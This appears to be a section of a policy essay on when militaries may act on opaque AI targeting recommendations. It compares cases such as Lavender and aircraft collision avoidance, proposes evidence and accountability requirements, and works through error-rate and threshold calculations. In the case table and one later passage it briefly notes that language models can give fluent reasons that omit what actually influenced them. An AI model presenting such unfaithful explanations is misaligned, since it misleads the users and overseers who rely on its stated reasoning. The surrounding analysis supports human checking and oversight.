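How much checking an opaque recommendation needs depends partly on whether anyone can contest the decision beforehand. It also depends on what people have in place of reasons, how well they learn from errors, whether they can undo the action, how long they have to decide, and whether an adversary adapts.

| Case | What stood in for reasons | Feedback on errors | Does an adversary adapt? | Can the act be undone? | Time to decide | Who can contest it |
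|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lavender | A score, and one reported check of several hundred names | Poor; the army reportedly listed everyone it killed as a terrorist | Yes | No | The army chose the hour; one officer reported taking 20 seconds | Nobody beforehand |
| Minab school | A database entry years out of date | Poor; an analyst's note never reached the database | Yes, but this did not cause the error | No | Days or more, for a fixed building | Nobody beforehand |
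| Surprising battle plans | The system's general reliability | Excellent in Go, poor in war | Yes | Partly, if the plan starts with a reversible step | Hours or days | The commander's staff |
| Reasons stated by language models | A fluent account that may omit what mattered | Good in experiments with planted hints, poor in daily use | Depends on the use | Depends on the use | Depends on the use | The user, by checking the claims |
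| Drug-detection dogs | Certification and controlled tests | Good in tests, patchy on the road | To a degree; smugglers hide drugs better | Partly; a court can exclude what the police found | Minutes | The driver, in court |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | Simulations and flight tests | Very good | No; the other aircraft cooperates | Usually | Seconds | The pilot, in a few kinds of emergency |
| Medicine | Clinical trials | Good where hospitals follow up their patients | No, but patients and equipment change | Sometimes | Minutes to weeks | The patient, who can refuse |
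| Credit scoring | The agency's statistics | One-sided; nobody learns whether refused customers would have paid | Slightly; applicants learn the rules | Mostly | Days | The applicant, through the agency and the courts |

### When acting without reasons was defensible

Pilots who obey TCAS and doctors who prescribe lithium have good grounds for acting without a full explanation. Other people have counted the errors on a well-defined task, and nobody is trying to deceive the system. Most mistakes also do little harm or are caught in time. The officers who approved Lavender's targets had none of these advantages.

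The civilian cases also went wrong when evidence, records or clear rules were missing, so they do not show that opaque systems are acceptable in civilian life but not in war. Hospitals started using Epic's sepsis model without knowing how well it worked on their own patients. Officer Wheetley kept no record of Aldo's false alerts. At Überlingen, TCAS gave both crews correct instructions, but the manuals did not make clear whether a pilot should obey TCAS or the controller.

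Lack of time excuses skipping a check only if the danger itself leaves no time for it, as happened at Überlingen. The demand for more targets in Gaza was not such a danger, so it did not excuse skipping checks.

In the worst cases, people mostly needed information other than the system's reasons. An officer using Lavender needed to know how often men with scores near the threshold were fighters, and to look at the file of the man in question. The staff who approved the Minab strike needed to know the date of a database entry. Reasons did matter in two of the civilian cases. Doctors discovered a dangerous pattern involving asthma because they could read one model's rules, and CK could not challenge her credit score without knowing what had produced it.

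These eight cases are not a representative sample. The public knows about Lavender and Minab because people died and journalists investigated, while armies rarely publish cases in which a system worked well. The comparison can therefore suggest what was missing when things went wrong, but not how often armies use these systems well.

### Six requirements

The cases support a standard under which a person may act on an opaque system's recommendation only if the first five conditions below hold.

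1. Somebody has measured how often the system errs on cases of this kind.
2. The user knows the source and date of each input that the recommendation depends on.
3. Somebody has made an independent check of this recommendation, and the check is stricter where a mistake would do more harm.
4. The record would let an outside investigator reconstruct the decision.
5. A named person answers for authorising the system for this use and has the power to withdraw it.
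6. If any of these is missing, nobody acts on the recommendation.

The last rule still allows people to act on other evidence. If a system of unknown accuracy flags a building and a patrol then sees rockets inside, the commander can rely on the patrol's report.

The check can also be less strict when waiting would do more harm. A pilot doesn't have to check a TCAS advisory independently, because a needless climb does little damage and a delay could kill everyone aboard. No check may be necessary when a mistake would do very little harm or a delay would be very dangerous.

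The listed requirements do not include an explanation of the output. Institutions still owe reasons to people such as CK, who can use them to contest a decision, and engineers still need explanations to find faults. But a convincing explanation cannot make up for an unmet requirement.

### What counts as evidence

A company may truthfully report that its system made no errors in 300 trials. If the true error rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. For an error rate of 1%, that is about 5%, so about one in 20 systems that err once in 100 cases would also make no errors in the test. The result therefore shows only that the error rate is probably below about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

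As a shortcut, after *n* trials without an error, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3 ÷ *n*. Thirty perfect trials are compatible with an error rate of nearly 10%, and it takes about 3,000 to bring the limit down to 0.1%. A single mistake in 300 trials raises the limit to about 1.6%. Even a 1% error rate would mean 370 mistakes on a list as long as Lavender's.

False alarms and misses need separate counts. Suppose 240 of the 300 trials used ordinary buildings and 60 used real military stores. A perfect result would put the upper bound at about 1.2% for the false alarm rate and about 5% for the miss rate. The trials must also be representative. Three hundred photographs of the same ten buildings provide little more evidence than one photograph of each, and a test in a desert is weak evidence of how the system would perform in a wooded valley.

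Some tasks are much harder to test than others. *AI for Military Decision Making* (CSET, Georgetown University, 2025) distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about how people will interact, and notes that the second kind lacks accurate models and directly observed data. A navy can therefore test a program that predicts a missile's path far more convincingly than one that predicts what an enemy general will do.

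A new version of the software needs new measurements. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends retesting a system whenever its use changes, when a modification alters how it works, or when its results in a real conflict fall short of expectations. It also says users should know if developers have tested the system only in simulations. A military could keep a few hundred test cases and run every new version on them overnight, but it would have to hide them from the developer, who could otherwise tune the system to pass.

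For provenance, the user needs to know when somebody last confirmed the fact that makes something a target. The ICRC wants the software to show how current its data is and how much weight the system gives that data. The acceptable age of the data depends on how quickly the fact can change. A railway bridge photographed last year is probably still a bridge, but a mobile phone can have a new owner within a week.

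An institution can test its records by giving an outsider 20 random past decisions and asking her to reconstruct them. If she can't tell what the approving officer saw, the form needs another field. The Political Declaration on military AI, a non-binding American text that 54 states had endorsed by September 2024, has a weaker requirement. The methods and documentation behind a system should be "transparent to and auditable by their relevant defense personnel" (quoted in West, 2024, *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*). This does not require the military to show anything to an outside investigator.

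The named authority should sign a document that lists the permitted uses, the test results she relied on, the date the approval expires and what would make her suspend it. One reason is the "many hands problem" that Blanchard and Bruun (2025) describe in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, in which a system's behaviour reflects decisions by many people from design to use. With one person named, an investigator knows whom to question first, though being named doesn't make her guilty of everyone else's mistakes. She must also be able to stop the system, as Michigan's hospital did when Covid patients set off too many sepsis alerts.

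The Pentagon's main policy on lethal autonomy does not provide such an authority for targeting software because it does not cover systems that recommend targets or rank courses of action, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems*.

### A suspected rocket store

Suppose an army is looking for rocket stores among 1,000 warehouses, and 200 of them hold rockets. Its system flags 90% of the stores and 5% of the ordinary warehouses. One of the flagged buildings is on the edge of a town, and an officer has to decide whether to recommend a strike.

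The authority has decided that striking an ordinary warehouse is 19 times as bad as leaving a store standing. If *p* is the probability that the building is a store, striking it has an expected harm of 19 × (1 − *p*), and leaving it has an expected harm of *p*. Striking does less expected harm only if *p* is more than 19 ÷ 20, or 95%. The number 19 is a moral judgement that nobody can derive from data. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. His ratio of 10 would give a threshold of about 91%.

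The system flags 180 stores and 40 ordinary warehouses, so a flagged building has an 82% chance of being a store. If the army struck all 220, the 40 mistakes would count as 760 units of harm, where one unit is the harm of missing a store. If it struck none, it would miss 180 stores, for 180 units. Acting on the output alone would therefore be much worse than ignoring the system, even though most of the strikes would hit stores.

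The officer asks a drone crew to watch the building overnight. In trials on buildings that the system had flagged, crews saw armed guards at 90% of the stores and 10% of the ordinary warehouses. Crews are thus nine times as likely to see guards at a store as at a warehouse, a likelihood ratio of 9. Seeing guards raises the odds from 4.5 to 1 to 40.5 to 1, a probability of 98%. If the crew sees no guards, the probability falls to 33%, and she should drop the target unless she finds better evidence.

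If the army checks all 220 buildings in this way, it will strike 162 stores and four ordinary warehouses and leave 18 of the flagged stores alone. The harm is then 4 × 19 + 18 = 94 units, about half the harm of ignoring the system. These totals leave out the 20 stores that the system never flagged, because they are the same in every version.

Suppose she consults a second program instead of the drone crew. It reads the same old database that led the first system to flag these buildings, so it confirms all 180 stores and all 40 ordinary warehouses. The probability stays at 82%. But if the program flags the same buildings as the first system, a separate test of it will still show 90% detection and 5% false alarms, a likelihood ratio of 18. A staff officer who multiplied the odds by 18 would wrongly get a probability of almost 99%. Testers must therefore test any check on buildings that the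 first system has already flagged.

The same calculation shows how strict the check must be when a mistake would do more harm.

| Harm of a wrongful strike, compared with a missed target | Probability needed | Likelihood ratio needed from the check |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 80% | None; the output gives 82% |
| 19 times | 95% | 4.2 |
| 99 times | 99% | 22 |
| 999 times | 99.9% | 222 |

A store next to a hospital might belong in one of the lower rows, where one night of drone footage would not be enough.

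These results depend on the base rate, which is usually the least certain number. If only 100 of the 1,000 warehouses were stores, the output would give 67%, and seeing guards would raise this to 94.7%, just below the threshold. If only 50 were stores, the final probability would be 90%. Before relying on the 98%, the officer would need to know where the estimate of 200 stores came from. She should also look for stronger evidence if a slightly lower estimate would change the decision.

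### Where existing proposals disagree

In the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), William Boothby, a retired British air commodore and former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, considers how far test results can replace an explanation. He worries that a system may give the right answers in tests for the wrong reasons, then apply the same logic in the field with disastrous results. He still expects states to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree, with national policy setting different thresholds for different uses and testers measuring each system against them. He suggests that, on a scale from zero to ten, a decision to use nuclear weapons might need a ten, while other uses of force would probably need a high or very high score.

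Boothby does not say how to measure the score. Measured error rates and a required probability would give his thresholds a definite meaning, but no system could then score a ten, because no finite number of perfect trials can show that a system never errs. His highest threshold therefore works as a ban on relying on such a system for nuclear decisions. The ICRC says outright that decision support systems must never be part of nuclear command and control. GC REAIM, an international commission that the Dutch government launched in 2023, also proposes red lines on AI in nuclear decision-making in *Responsible by Design* (2025).

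Assaad and Dorsey (2025) would not accept test results so readily. In *Designing Lawful Military AI*, they consider black-box models "that cannot be interrogated for their reasoning processes" ill-suited to military decisions. If interrogation means asking a language model for its reasons, a model could pass by giving reasons that omit what influenced it. If it means changing an input to see whether the recommendation changes, investigators can do that even with a system whose steps nobody can follow. Assaad and Dorsey are right to want systems designed from the start to allow this. But their rule, read strictly, would exclude a system that a drone crew could check reliably and admit one whose reasoning is readable but that used a database from 2015.

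The ICRC takes a position between these two. It wants a ban on autonomous weapons whose workings a user cannot understand, predict or explain, because the user could not limit their effects. It and the United Nations renewed their call for binding rules in August 2026, warning that the world was "dangerously close" to letting machines target people autonomously (Al-Monitor, 2026). For decision support, it recommends making systems as explainable as possible but does not call for a ban on opaque ones. It adds that no output should be the only basis for a legal assessment, and that users must cross-check outputs against all other reasonably available intelligence.

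This difference in treatment makes sense only if the human actually decides. Blanchard and Bruun cite the American Patriot missile system, which has one mode in which the operator decides whether to fire and another in which the operator does not. They warn that a decision-support system can effectively become an autonomous weapon if its operator passively approves recommendations. An independent check would help prevent that. The ICRC's cross-checking has the same aim, but a hurried officer could claim to have done it by consulting a second database that had copied the first, so the standard here requires evidence of how much the check adds.

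The proposals also differ on who should set the limits. Boothby would leave this to states. He thinks commanders may assume they can lawfully use the systems their state issues, within the stated limits. CSET wants commanders to decide when, where and in what context their forces may use a system, and to adjust its settings as conditions change. A commander knows local conditions better than a ministry does, but she may be under pressure to produce more targets and could lower a threshold, as the Israeli military reportedly did with Lavender. One solution would be for the named authority to set minimum requirements that commanders could tighten but not relax.

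CSET's other recommendations would supply some of the evidence the standard requires. CSET wants operators involved in lethal operations to pass examinations, units to renew their certification regularly, and a "responsible AI officer" in each unit to document errors and report them to a higher authority. That officer would be well placed to notice a problem but might not have the power to withdraw the system.

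West argues that existing law makes commanders and states responsible for what happens when they use AI. In her view, the remaining work is to ensure that commanders have predictable systems, proper training and disciplined forces. These would help against erratic software and careless use, but they would have done less at Minab, where a predictable system could have proposed the school every time and a well-trained officer might not have known that the entry was old.

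International discussion is less specific. Blanchard and Bruun describe three options for governments: include decision support in the existing talks on autonomous weapons, create a separate process for it, or give it no special treatment. They recommend that states consider a separate process, but do not say how much evidence an army should have before a strike. GC REAIM advocates "responsibility by design", which means building ethical and legal compliance into a system from the earliest stage of development, and into the institutions that use it. A text from the 2026 summit on military AI, on the website of Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, only takes note of the commission's report, without committing anyone to follow it.

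Even when a state reviews whether a system is lawful, its approval may not cover how people later use it. The ICRC holds that states must review decision support systems that affect how forces use weapons, but Blanchard and Bruun find it unclear how far the treaty duty extends to these systems. Assaad and Dorsey think Lavender could in principle have passed such a review, because the main problem was how the army used it. They also cite Maven, which its operators adapted from video analysis to targeting. Under the standard, approval to search drone footage would not have covered proposing strikes.

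### Does the law reduce to a ratio of harms?

Lawyers can object that an officer must not decide whether to kill people by comparing a number with 95%. In its comments on Holland Michel's report, the ICRC writes that technical indicators can never replace the human judgements the law requires, such as whether a person or object is a lawful target. Blanchard and Bruun ask whether relying on probabilistic advice could erode duties that depend on the context of each attack.

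The objection is correct, though limited. The law does not let an officer stop verifying at 98% if she could easily send a patrol to look inside the building. It also forbids her to attack a building she is certain holds rockets if the expected civilian deaths would be excessive. And no ratio could justify attacking someone she knows to be a civilian. The threshold can therefore only rule out a strike, and an officer who reaches it still has all her legal duties.

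Another danger is that officers will treat 95% as permission, much as Dorsey fears they treat casualty cutoffs. It would be safer for the authority to do the calculation when approving the system and turn it into a rule, such as "no strike on a flagged warehouse unless a drone crew has seen armed guards". The officer would then think about the guards, the nearby houses and the people inside instead of a percentage.

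Any army that acts on uncertain evidence accepts some risk of killing the wrong people, whether or not it names a figure. Some people will still find it offensive to treat one wrongful strike as equal to 19 missed targets, but if the army writes that figure down, a court, a parliament or its own lawyers can argue that 19 is far too low.

### Is the standard too slow against a faster enemy?

Armies adopt these systems largely for speed. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process*, an article in a Marine Corps University journal, describes a critical need to "act effectively and decisively first". An enemy that fires without checking may destroy a launcher or a headquarters while its opponent is still waiting for a drone to check.

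Most of the requirements take no time during a battle. The army can measure error rates, appoint the authority and date its data beforehand, and the software can save most of the record automatically. Only the independent check and a few written lines delay the strike. The threshold for acting is also lower when waiting is very dangerous. If letting an incoming missile through is as bad as firing at a harmless object, a crew needs only a 50% probability that the object is a missile, and a well-tested warning may be enough by itself. The same crew would need much more evidence if the object could be an airliner.

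Delay can also be useful. The ICRC notes that soldiers already use "tactical patience", slowing down to reduce civilian casualties. Blanchard and Bruun point out that faster decisions can expose civilians to more attacks before anyone discovers they are there. In the 1,000-warehouse example, skipping the drone check would save a night but add 36 wrongful strikes.

The standard still has a drawback when targets move. If a suspected launcher stops for ten minutes and a drone needs an hour to reach it, an army following the standard will sometimes let a real launcher escape. An enemy that works this out may start moving its launchers every ten minutes. The authority could allow a weaker check for launchers that are about to fire, but officers would then have a reason to describe every target that way. To catch this, inspectors could compare how often each unit claimed urgency with later evidence.

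Boothby predicts that a state fighting for its survival will vigorously pursue any technology it expects to give it a significant advantage, even if some readings of the law prohibit it. He may be right, but striking targets without checking them would not necessarily win the war, because missiles fired at empty warehouses can't be used against warehouses that hold supplies.

### Does it ask more of machines than of human advisers?

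A commander will often act on a scout's report without first testing the scout in 300 trials. Human advisers make mistakes too, and if a machine makes fewer, holding it to a stricter standard could lead to more deaths.

Boothby accepts that people make mistakes, and probably make more of them as the pace of war increases. He sees the key difference as being that people can identify, understand and learn from a human mistake, but may not discover in time, or at all, what went wrong inside an AI system. This probably gives people too much credit, since they often misreport their own reasons.

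A better reason for treating them differently is scale. One version of a model may assess 1,000 buildings in a day and make the same mistake about every greenhouse among them. A model is also much easier to test. An army can test a program on 300 old photographs in an afternoon, but it could never send a scout on 300 trial patrols before trusting him.

Some of the requirements should also apply to people. The entry that led to the Minab strike came from a human analyst, and so did the mistaken address of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. An army would protect more people if it required a date, an independent check and a proper record for every planned strike on a building, not only for those proposed by software.

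If a machine makes fewer errors than the staff in tests on the same cases, the army has a good reason to use it, but that does not make its output sufficient on its own. Suppose analysts working alone are right about 70% of the warehouses they select, and the machine is right about 82% of those it selects. Both are below the 95% the authority requires, so an officer should send the drone whichever of them chose the building.
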